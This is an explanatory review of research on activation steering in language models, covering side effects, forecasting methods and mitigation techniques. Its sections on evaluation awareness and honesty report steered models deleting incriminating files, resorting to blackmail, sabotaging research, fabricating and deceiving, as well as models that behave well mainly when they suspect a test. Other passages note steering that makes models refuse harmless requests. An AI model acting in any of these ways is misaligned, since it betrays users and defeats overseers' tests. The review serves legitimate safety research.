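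Later layers alone can cause steering toward one behavior to change another, even when the directions for the two behaviors are orthogonal. Suppose the direction for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the direction for disclosing uncertainty is (0, 1), and that a few layers later each behavior still depends on the activation's component along its own direction. Suppose also that the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1). Steering toward thoroughness then raises the component for disclosing uncertainty by 0.5, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty lowers the component for thoroughness by 0.5. The cosine between the two original directions is zero and predicts neither effect.

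When steering A toward B and steering B toward A have effects of opposite sign, a symmetric measure can predict only one of the two signs correctly. If 18 to 26% of pairs are like this, a perfect symmetric measure could still predict 87 to 91% of the signs in this group. Asymmetry therefore limits how well cosines can predict signs, but most of their poor performance must have other causes.

### A forecast from unsteered text

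Ong and colleagues built a forecaster that accounts for the later layers and needs no steered text. They collected 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, compared with the roughly 128,000 steered replies used for each full matrix, and recorded activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on. They fit a matrix W to these data to predict the later activation from the earlier one, and a probe r for each behavior to predict the judge's score from the later activation. Both fits use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients.

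The forecast for a steering vector v is then

predicted side effect = (Wv)·r

This is the readout formula with v replaced by Wv, an estimate of what the push becomes. The predicted effect of steering behavior A on behavior B can differ from that of steering B on A, because the formula uses the steered behavior's vector and the measured behavior's probe. It also works when nobody has managed to steer the measured behavior, since it needs only a probe for that behavior.

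The team tested the forecaster on steering vectors whose side effects it had not seen. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the layer map, v·r | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
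| Probe with the layer map, (Wv)·r | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the side effects of the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Best possible, given noise in the measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

When the team held out the measured behavior instead of the steered one, the forecaster's correlations were 0.27, 0.34 and 0.37. It significantly outperformed the plain cosine in five of the six comparisons. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably in ordinary text. Across all 67 behaviors, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.30, and in Gemma-3-12B the probe did slightly better without the layer map.

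The forecaster is more useful for predicting whether a behavior will increase or decrease. Among the 10% of side effects that it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But the plain cosine got the sign right for 66 to 75% of its own top predictions. On the pairs where both methods could make a prediction, the forecaster's lead was 1 to 4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The forecaster has clearer advantages in ranking the side effects and in making predictions for behaviors that have no steering vector.

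It is weak at finding the largest effects. The top 10% of its predictions included only 18 to 23% of the largest 10% of actual side effects, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the large effects it did find, it predicted the sign correctly at least 90% of the time.

Some behaviors move easily whatever the vector, so the size of a side effect depends more on which behavior is measured than on which is steered. The measured behavior explained 34 to 49% of the variation in size, while the steered behavior explained 5 to 15%. For each vector, the team picked the five behaviors most likely to change a lot. Choosing the behaviors that other vectors had moved most was right 42 to 54% of the time, compared with 25 to 34% for the forecaster. However, this method requires measurements from other vectors, which an engineer starting on a new model will not have.

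Most of the forecaster's error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the estimate Wv with the actual change in the later activation, which requires running the steered model, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, hardly better overall than before. But when they refitted the readouts using measured side effects of other vectors, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text extract.

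One likely reason is that such a probe can rely on anything that accompanies a behavior in ordinary text. A probe for hedging might partly detect long, careful explanations, and steering can change those without changing the hedging. An engineer who has already measured several vectors on a model can correct for this, and is therefore much more likely to predict the next vector's effects correctly.

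## Steering toward safer dispositions: what changed besides the intended trait

Researchers cannot yet predict the side effects of steering well enough to skip measuring them, so a claim that steering made a model safer depends on what they measured afterwards. They have steered models to be less biased, more honest and less willing to take risks. They have also used steering to audit whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

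### Social bias

In an early attempt, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse autoencoder features related to bias and politics. The researchers evaluated every feature on two knowledge tests, multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, and BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias. Scores on the knowledge tests stayed roughly stable at steering factors between −5 and 5.

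Within that range, some features had larger effects outside their apparent topic than within it. Moving a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A "pro-life" feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A feature's label describes the texts on which it is active, so a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias won't necessarily make answers less biased when an engineer adds it.

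Two other features worked better, lowering the bias scores in all nine categories. The "neutrality" feature slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, but the "multiple perspectives" feature did not. At a factor of 5, "multiple perspectives" lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, but the overall bias score by only about 3%.

All the scored tests were multiple-choice, so they could not show whether a less biased Claude also refused more, hedged more or became evasive in its written answers. In a small comparison, prompting produced a similar mix of intended and unintended effects, so these side effects are not unique to steering.

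*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, presented at ICML in 2025, found that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned versions. Summary scores hid this difference.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 sentences, each with a stereotyped completion, one that reverses the stereotype, and one unrelated to the sentence. The score is twice the number of times the model picks whichever relevant completion it chooses less often, so a model gets 100 if it splits evenly between the two relevant completions and never picks an unrelated one.

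| | Stereotyped | Reversed | Unrelated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48 | 32 | 20 | 64 |
| Steering that reduces stereotypes | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Steering that reduces unrelated answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

Both kinds of steering add 16 points. But the three counts clearly show that the model that stopped giving unrelated answers now picks the stereotype 60 times instead of 48.

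The paper's explanation, which is only a hypothesis, is that fine-tuning makes activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so unrelated behaviors overlap more. The finding is still a good reason to repeat bias tests on the exact version of a model that people will use. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) gives a more favorable account of steering against bias. It builds a vector from 300 examples for each of eight kinds of bias, picks the layer where the examples separate best, and tunes the strength on validation data. If the tuning relies on a summary score like the one above, either kind of improvement will count.

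### Character traits

Anthropic's persona-vectors research (2025) targeted character traits, namely sycophancy, malice and a tendency to hallucinate. A language model turns a written description of each trait into instructions that elicit or suppress it. The engineer then averages the activations of the model to be steered over its replies under each set of instructions, and subtracts one average from the other to get the vector. Like other differences of means, the vector can pick up incidental changes, such as a warmer tone.

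Subtracting a persona vector at run time weakens the trait but can also lower general ability. The researchers instead steered the model toward the unwanted trait during training. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer conversations that happen to reward flattery. Normally, training would change the weights so that the model flatters more. If the engineer adds the persona vector for sycophancy throughout training, the vector already pushes the activations toward flattery, so training changes the weights less in that direction. The engineer removes the vector after training.

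Steering only during training avoids modifying the activations while people use the model, but it makes side effects harder to find. An engineer can test run-time steering by comparing the same model with the vector on and off. Testing steering during training requires comparing the model with another one fine-tuned on the same data without the vector, and two training runs can also differ by chance. The engineer also can't lower the steering strength after training.

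Reducing a trait can also overshoot. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes an experiment that exaggerated the changes between an earlier version of the model and the final one. The exaggerated model was blunter, and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user by offering a reality check. Anthropic thinks this probably came from its efforts to reduce sycophancy. The experiment amplified differences in word probabilities rather than adding a steering vector, but a vector against sycophancy could plausibly have the same effect. In the models that Li and colleagues tested, sycophancy vectors pointed against the refusal direction, so subtracting one could also make a model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

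Steering toward a pleasant mood isn't necessarily safe. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, while vectors for a rigorous persona made it take fewer.

When steering toward honesty, the steering strength can determine whether a vector helps or harms. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) subtracted deception directions from a model on prompts where it sometimes deceived without being told to. The paper extracted these directions from either spontaneous or instructed deception, and either at the end of the prompt or from the reply. Without steering, the model fabricated something 6.2% of the time. The table shows the rate with steering.

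| Direction subtracted | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception, from the prompt | 1.0% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Instructed deception, from the reply | 1.1% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| Spontaneous deception, from the prompt | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| Spontaneous deception, from the reply | 2.3% | 20.4% | 35.8% |
| Range of six random directions | 4.5–7.0% | 4.1–10.5% | 3.1–11.8% |

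At a strength of 0.5, every deception direction reduced fabrication below the range of the random directions, though six random directions allow only a rough comparison. Stronger steering could make the model less honest. At 1.5, subtracting the direction derived from spontaneously deceptive replies made the model fabricate almost six times as often as it did without steering. With the same direction, deception by omission fell from 49.7% to 37.4% at the lowest strength but rose to 75.4% at the highest.

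### Steering against evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will pass safety tests but may misbehave in ordinary use. Developers therefore use steering to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, then check whether the model still behaves well.

Steering a model's awareness of being tested can change both what it says and what it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering toward an evaluation direction made Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models more likely to say they were being tested. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness can change how readily reasoning models comply with harmful requests.

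Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The controls were ten random features, scaled to the same length as the other features.

The main test put the model in 100 invented situations where it could gain from doing something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, it said more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test, and it never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made it mention tests less often. Some vectors also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of cases and usually in 5% or fewer. The random features reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misbehavior. For comparison, the older Claude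 Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of cases without steering.

Misbehavior rose from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, which is only one or a few replies, while it stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids misbehavior partly, but not entirely, because it recognizes tests.

That conclusion is sound only if the vectors affect misbehavior solely by changing how much the model suspects a test. If a vector also weakens the model's wariness of fraud, the steered model will misbehave more even where it never suspected a test, and the auditors will overestimate how much its good behavior depends on that suspicion. They can also underestimate it. Losing the suspicion might raise misbehavior by 8 points while an unrelated gain in caution lowers it by 8. The auditors would then see no change and wrongly conclude that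 the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

Subtracting the "fake or suspicious content" feature, for example, increased several kinds of concerning behavior in longer, multi-turn audits. But noticing that something is fake helps a model recognize scams as well as tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors may combine awareness with alignment, but considers this unlikely because the prompts do not mention good or bad behavior and the features do not seem to encode it. This is fairly weak reassurance, since Anthropic's own bias study found that a feature's apparent topic did not reliably predict its effects.

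Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files, without the reasoning that usually comes before such an act. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering had made it reason less well. In the longer audits, most of the additional misbehavior was compliance with harmful instructions, which would also fit impaired judgment.

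The results from the random features are evidence against general disruption as the cause of the misbehavior, but not against a direct effect on caution. The random features were matched in length only to the other features, not to the four vectors from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied.

### Trains, books and blackmail

Anthropic built control vectors for Claude Mythos Preview in the same general way as the awareness vectors. The three awareness vectors came from contrasting prompts about recognizing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The control vectors came from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Anthropic steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average activation length in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that didn't degrade the text.

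Subtracting the awareness vectors from an early version of the model made it more cooperative with misuse. Average deception scores also rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Subtracting the vectors had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation, and the control vectors had modest or nonsignificant effects. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

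Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that similar controls gave a much less reassuring result at the UK's AI Security Institute. The Institute's researchers repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. One control vector, derived from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered toward the bottom shelf, but when steered toward the top shelf it said that it was in a test and did not blackmail anyone.

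One likely reason is that two sentences differing by a single word have similar activations, so the difference between them is small. Scaling it up also magnifies any accidental features of the wording. Averaging over many pairs removes some of these features, but a vector from one pair keeps them all.

Because controls like these can push behavior either way, auditors should report each one separately, not just their average. The effects also did not always grow steadily with steering strength. The Institute's researchers still believe Anthropic's experiments probably show a real dependence on evaluation awareness, but they want more work before anyone relies on the results.

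Anthropic had seen a similar rise in cooperation with misuse when it steered Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's two interpretations in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The first is that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. The second is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Thezvi remarks that this should not be very hard to test.

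One partial test is to steer the model on prompts where it shows no sign of awareness when unsteered. A vector that works by removing awareness should do little on these prompts, but one that acts directly on caution should still work. Such prompts should be common, because Anthropic found no sign of awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 83% of Claude Mythos Preview's turns in its audits. The test is only partial because awareness can escape detection. In the deleted-files case, the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned a test. Anthropic takes the effect of steering there as a hint of unspoken awareness, but the vector could equally have acted directly on caution.

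### Whether the steering removed the awareness

If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested leaves its behavior unchanged, the result is reassuring only if the model stopped suspecting a test, and it may have only stopped mentioning its suspicion. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They trained two more copies of the model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. A judge model then checked the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested.

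In three alignment tests, steering against awareness reduced both spoken awareness and awareness in the descriptions, and stronger steering reduced them more. Six other tests showed almost no awareness of either kind before steering, which left little to reduce. The two measures may fall together partly because the team steered at every layer, including the one the descriptions are based on. Subtracting an awareness vector there removes some of what the describing model would report, even if the steered model's behavior doesn't depend on that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nobody can check the descriptions against what the model believes.

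The effects of steering are easier to check in a model trained to have a known hidden behavior. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) used a model trained to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects) in tests but not in deployment. Steering made the model behave in tests as it does in deployment. This is a useful positive control because it shows that a vector can suppress a behavior that depends on the model's awareness of being tested. But type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so the result does not show that the vector leaves the model's caution unchanged.

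Suppression can also be incomplete. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also measures awareness through a marker in the model's output. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, and steering vectors reduced it less. If a vector removes only half of a model's suspicion, an audit that uses the vector will understate how much the model's behavior depends on that suspicion.

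Off-target effects limit what a negative result can show. When *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) removed an awareness direction from two models, neither showed more self-preservation. This is evidence against the models hiding self-preservation during tests only if the removal worked and did not directly reduce self-preservation.

Evaluation awareness is also hard to isolate from other concepts. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Vectors for different kinds of test may also have different side effects. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* found that steering a model toward believing that software would grade its work made it less agreeable, more Machiavellian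 and slightly worse at mathematics. Steering it away from believing that a human would grade its work did not have the same effect on alignment. The discussion of that paper gives a cosine of about 0.8 between the vectors for human and automated grading. At that cosine, each vector still has a component perpendicular to the other that is about 60% of its own length, which could produce different side effects.

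Steering meant to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested could instead create that suspicion. After fine-tuning to detect added vectors, the best of seven models in *Steering Awareness* detected them 95.5% of the time, with no false alarms on clean inputs. Ordinary models have not had this training, but a model that noticed changes to its activations would have a new reason to think it was being tested.

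### What a model says about itself and what it does

Asking a steered model about its own character takes much less effort than observing how it acts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers are a good guide to behavior. They steered four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from taking risks. They measured behavior with two psychology games in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon, deciding how far to pursue a reward at the risk of a loss. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take part in risky activities.

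The vectors came from four sources: instructions for a game, such as to flip as many cards as possible; the model's own riskier and safer choices in that game; descriptions of a risk-taking person; and broad personality profiles that never mention risk. One of the vectors from the third source was made with the persona-vector recipe.

For each vector, the team took the difference between steering toward risk and steering against it. They divided this by the standard deviation of the same difference across eight random directions per model. They counted an effect if it differed from the random directions' average by more than 3.5 of these standard deviations in the intended direction. The table gives the median effects.

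| Source of the vector | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behavior in none of 40 combinations of method, model and game. Raising the strength to eight times the main setting did not help. Random directions usually have small effects, so an effect of 42 units need not mean a dramatic change in how the model plays. But the pattern was the same when the team measured the effects directly in log-odds.

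Much of the instructions' effect on behavior came from something other than risk, though they seemed to change both behavior and self-report. The phrase "as many cards as possible" also favors large numbers, and in the card game a larger number is the riskier answer. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for cues like this, covering quantities, wording and answer format, and removed them from the vectors. The instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on behavior, which was too small to count as an effect at any steering strength.

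The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on behavior after the same removal, but only 7% of the effect carried over from one game to the other. They therefore seem to encode a way of playing one game more than a general preference for risk.

The team also added the behavior and self-report vectors together. When both pointed toward risk or both pointed away from it, the model's self-reports and behavior shifted in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the team reversed the self-report vector, self-reports and behavior shifted in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Steering can therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks.

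A questionnaire therefore cannot show that steering has changed a disposition. A model steered toward caution with a vector built from trait descriptions could score as more cautious on a personality test but keep taking the same risks. A questionnaire cannot reliably rule out side effects either, because a steered model may start to act differently while still describing itself as cautious.

The study covers a single trait, and each game involved single decisions rather than the long series of actions that an agent takes. Results may differ for other traits. Sycophancy, for example, occurs in the written reply itself, so a judge that scores replies to real questions measures it directly. Risk-taking and sabotage consist of actions, so an engineer has to give the steered model something to do in order to measure them.

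## Methods that limit collateral change

An engineer can reduce a vector's side effects by lowering the steering strength, but this also weakens the intended effect. Researchers have looked for better options, such as screening out disruptive vectors, removing the part of a vector that overlaps with a protected behavior, finding a less disruptive way to reach the same alignment, and steering only the inputs that need it. Most tests of these methods cover knowledge, reasoning and fluency, although the largest side effects in *SteeringSafety* were in social behaviors and moral judgment.

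### Rejecting vectors that change ordinary text

The simplest method is to run the steered and unsteered models on ordinary requests and discard any vector that changes the predictions too much. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the unsteered model gives word w a probability p(w) and the steered model gives it q(w), then

KL = Σ p(w) · ln(p(w)/q(w))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the unsteered model starts its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time, "I" 30% of the time and something else 10% of the time. If steering changes these figures to 50%, 40% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.02. If it swaps the first two, the divergence is about 0.21.

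In the 2025 version of their benchmark, Siu and colleagues ran their experiments both with and without this screen. Without the screen, steering worked at least as well for removing refusal and reducing hallucination, but entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled. The screen therefore limits changes in behaviors it does not measure, such as sycophancy. Some of this benefit probably comes from weaker steering settings, since the comparison did not hold the intended effect constant.

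The screen covers only the first word, so it can miss a reply that begins as before and turns flattering later. The average can also hide a large change on a few prompts. If steering has no effect on 95% of prompts and causes a divergence of 1.9 on the rest, the average is 0.095, just under the study's limit of 0.1.

An engineer could close some of these gaps by measuring the divergence at every word of a reply, on prompts that elicit the protected behaviors. But a vector for conciseness should change the wording of nearly every reply, so a strict limit on divergence would rule out the vector because of its intended effect.

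### Projecting out protected behaviors

If the engineer knows which behavior to protect, they can project that behavior's direction out of the steering vector, which makes the vector perpendicular to it. If the cosine between the original vector and that direction was 0.6, the corrected vector is 80% as long as the original. Scaling it back to the original length multiplies its remaining components by 1.25, including any overlap with behaviors the engineer did not think to protect.

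Experiments on refusal suggest that this correction is weak. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their vectors, most of the effect on jailbreaks remained. Partial orthogonalization also did not prevent the loss of safety under attack that Goyal and Daumé III found.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested the idea on the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. Their strictest version adjusted all five trait vectors together so that every pair was perpendicular. A judge model then scored the replies for each trait from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in score between steering toward a trait and steering against it for Llama-3-8B.

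| Steered trait | Intended change, original vectors | Intended change, perpendicular vectors | Largest side effect, original vectors | Largest side effect, perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | +2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
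| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | +2.8 (conscientiousness) | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Even with perpendicular vectors, steering toward openness changed neuroticism slightly more than openness. Averaged over the five traits, the largest side effect shrank only from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama-3-8B and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral-8B. Fluency also suffered, at about 4.4 when Llama was steered toward openness, compared with 5.0 in the group's earlier work with uncorrected vectors.

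These figures may understate the benefit of projection. The steering changed most traits by about 3 of a possible 4 points, so many side effects may have been near their maximum, and weaker steering might have shown a clearer benefit. The judge could also have rated cheerful, curious replies as agreeable and calm because those qualities usually go together in people. That would produce side effects in the scores regardless of the vectors' geometry.

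*PERSONA* (2026) found a milder side effect when it steered a model toward nervousness and measured carelessness. It did not make the two vectors perpendicular, and their correlation was 0.60, yet carelessness changed only 18% as much as nervousness. This result covers a single pair of traits, but together with the Big Five results, it suggests that side effects can be larger or smaller than the overlap between vectors would imply.

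Steering vectors sometimes interfere with each other because of the examples used to build them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends making vectors perpendicular before combining them, but reports that this does not eliminate interference. Its vectors for sycophancy and warmth were hard to separate because some training examples meant to show only one trait showed both. Even after the correction, hardly any examples showed warmth without sycophancy. Writing more of those examples would address the problem directly.

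### A cheaper route to the same alignment

Projection protects only the directions the engineer lists. Nguyen and colleagues instead propose COAST, which is meant to limit change along all meaningful directions at once. It is based on the fact that many different steered activations align equally well with the steering direction, and some of them may disturb other behaviors less.

COAST first rescales the activation h to length 1. It then looks for a new activation x, also of length 1, that satisfies

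dᵀx = α

where d is the steering direction and dᵀx is another way to write the dot product d·x. Here α is the desired cosine between d and x, not the steering strength. If d points to the north pole of a globe, the activations that meet both conditions form a circle of latitude. After choosing one, COAST restores the activation's original length.

To choose among them, COAST minimizes the collateral damage

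(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is a table with one row and one column for each number in the activation. Nguyen and colleagues compute it from the activations on 100,000 tokens of web text. Each entry is the average product of two of the activation's numbers, so it is large and positive when both are usually large and have the same sign. Changes along directions where ordinary activations are large therefore cost more.

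Suppose an activation has three numbers, h = (1, 0, 0), with d = (0, 0, 1) and α = 0.6. Σ has ones on the diagonal, 0.8 in the two entries that link the second and third numbers, and zeros elsewhere. Rotating h directly toward d gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). The change is δ = (−0.2, 0, 0.6), so δᵀΣδ = 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40.

Now let x = (a, b, 0.6), where a² + b² = 0.64 keeps the length at 1. The cost becomes

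(a − 1)² + b² + 0.36 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × b = 2 − 2a + 0.96b

which is lowest at about (0.72, −0.35, 0.6), where it is 0.225. This point is farther from h than the direct rotation is, but it costs 44% less. Raising the third number disturbs whatever depends on the second and third numbers together, and lowering the second number offsets part of that. If all directions were equally costly, the direct rotation would be the best choice.

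The example also shows a weakness in the cost formula. The second and third numbers normally rise and fall together, so an activation with −0.35 in one and 0.6 in the other is unusual. COAST favors changes along directions in which ordinary activations rarely vary, and the formula does not account for the risk that such changes will activate parts of the network in unfamiliar ways.

In practice, COAST starts from the direct rotation and takes a single step toward the best point. In the example, a step of the size Nguyen and colleagues used would reduce the objective to about 0.28. Text generation was 0.9 to 4.0% slower with COAST than without steering.

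Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests. They then measured the models' accuracy on six small benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, misconceptions and math. At the same rate of compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered by adding a vector. COAST also raised compliance by up to 30% over Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane.

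Little of this advantage seems to come from Σ, because direct rotation did almost as well. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods' compliance rates differed by at most 2.1 percentage points, and COAST's was lower in one of the four models. Their average accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points. COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher on math in all four models, but that test had only 100 problems.

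The methods also differed in how much they changed each token, which may explain more of the gap. For COAST and direct rotation, the team multiplied the target alignment by how much of the direction each token already contained. Tokens with almost none of it therefore hardly changed, whereas adding a vector shifted every token equally. Under this rule, steering also never increased an activation's alignment with the direction. That suits suppressing refusal, but the results provide little evidence about adding a trait such as conciseness.

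COAST was not tuned to protect the six benchmarks, so they are a fair test of whether it preserves general ability. But Nguyen and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, moral judgment or any similar behavior, so COAST has not been tested in the areas where removing refusal tends to do the most damage.

### Steering only when the input calls for it

All of these methods steer every prompt, but conditional steering first checks whether to steer a given prompt. One version, CAST, compares the model's activations with a direction for the relevant kind of input and steers only if the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.

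When Siu and colleagues replaced their KL screen with this check, steering removed refusal as well as it did with no screen, and entanglement stayed closer to its level with the KL screen. Steering with the check also generally reduced hallucination more than steering with the KL screen or no screen, with only slightly more entanglement. The check worked poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias resemble the ordinary instructions the team used to set the threshold, so the model was steered too often.

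Entanglement fell under refusal steering because questions that test sycophancy do not look like harmful requests, so they usually do not trigger the steering. This benefits users, but the vector itself is no more specific than before, and its side effects can return in full on any prompt that does trigger the steering.

A yes-or-no check also treats borderline and obvious cases alike. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace it with a number g between 0 and 1 for each token at each layer. Their method, DSAS, sets the activation to

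h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

where T(h) is the fully steered activation. If T adds a vector, then g = 0.1 adds a tenth of it. A simple classifier at each layer computes g, after learning to separate examples of the unwanted behavior from control examples that steering should leave alone. If a layer's activations do not distinguish the two, g stays near 0.5 and steering there is moderate for every input.

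To reduce toxic language, the team used 32 toxic sentences, 32 nontoxic ones to steer toward and another 32 as controls. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table gives the resulting toxicity of the models' replies.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
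| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Added vector, same strength for every token | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Same kind of vector, scaled by DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

DSAS also improved two other steering methods in all three models, although in Qwen2.5-7B those combinations left more toxicity than CAST did.

To demonstrate the scaling on a harmless topic, the team steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With ordinary steering, the continuation turned into a passage about computer code, but with DSAS at twice the overall strength, it remained a story about an old man.

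The main toxicity results measure side effects only on Wikipedia text and MMLU questions, the kind of neutral material that the control examples are meant to protect. They do not show whether the model becomes evasive or preachy when it answers an abusive message, where steering is strongest. Scaling steering by input also helps little when the engineer wants a disposition in every reply, such as conciseness, because steering then has to stay on for all of them.

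### Activation capping along the assistant axis

Activation capping also adapts the steering to each input, but without a separate classifier. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions normally and while playing up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. They subtracted the average activation for fully adopted roles from the average for normal answers. The resulting direction measures how close a model is to its usual assistant character.

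Conversations about a user's emotional distress or the model's own consciousness tended to move the model away from the assistant end, where harmful replies were more common. Capping prevents this by setting a minimum τ for the activation's component along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. The method leaves an activation with a component of 7 unchanged. If the component is 2, the method adds 3 to bring it up to the minimum.

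Lu and colleagues capped activations in eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B. This cut harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a character by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. They tested emotional intelligence because they suspected that capping might weaken softer skills, so their check was broader than most methods receive. In replayed conversations, the capped models also stopped encouraging a user's delusions and social isolation.

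However, the team used the same tests to choose among many combinations of layers and minimums, so the results on new prompts could be somewhat worse. They also set the minimum close to the average for normal assistant answers. Capping therefore probably alters many ordinary replies a little, as well as those that have drifted.

Creative writing is an obvious place to look for side effects. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice also moved the model away from the assistant end, so capping would act on a novelist's harmless request. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, or measures whether a capped model refuses harmless requests more often.

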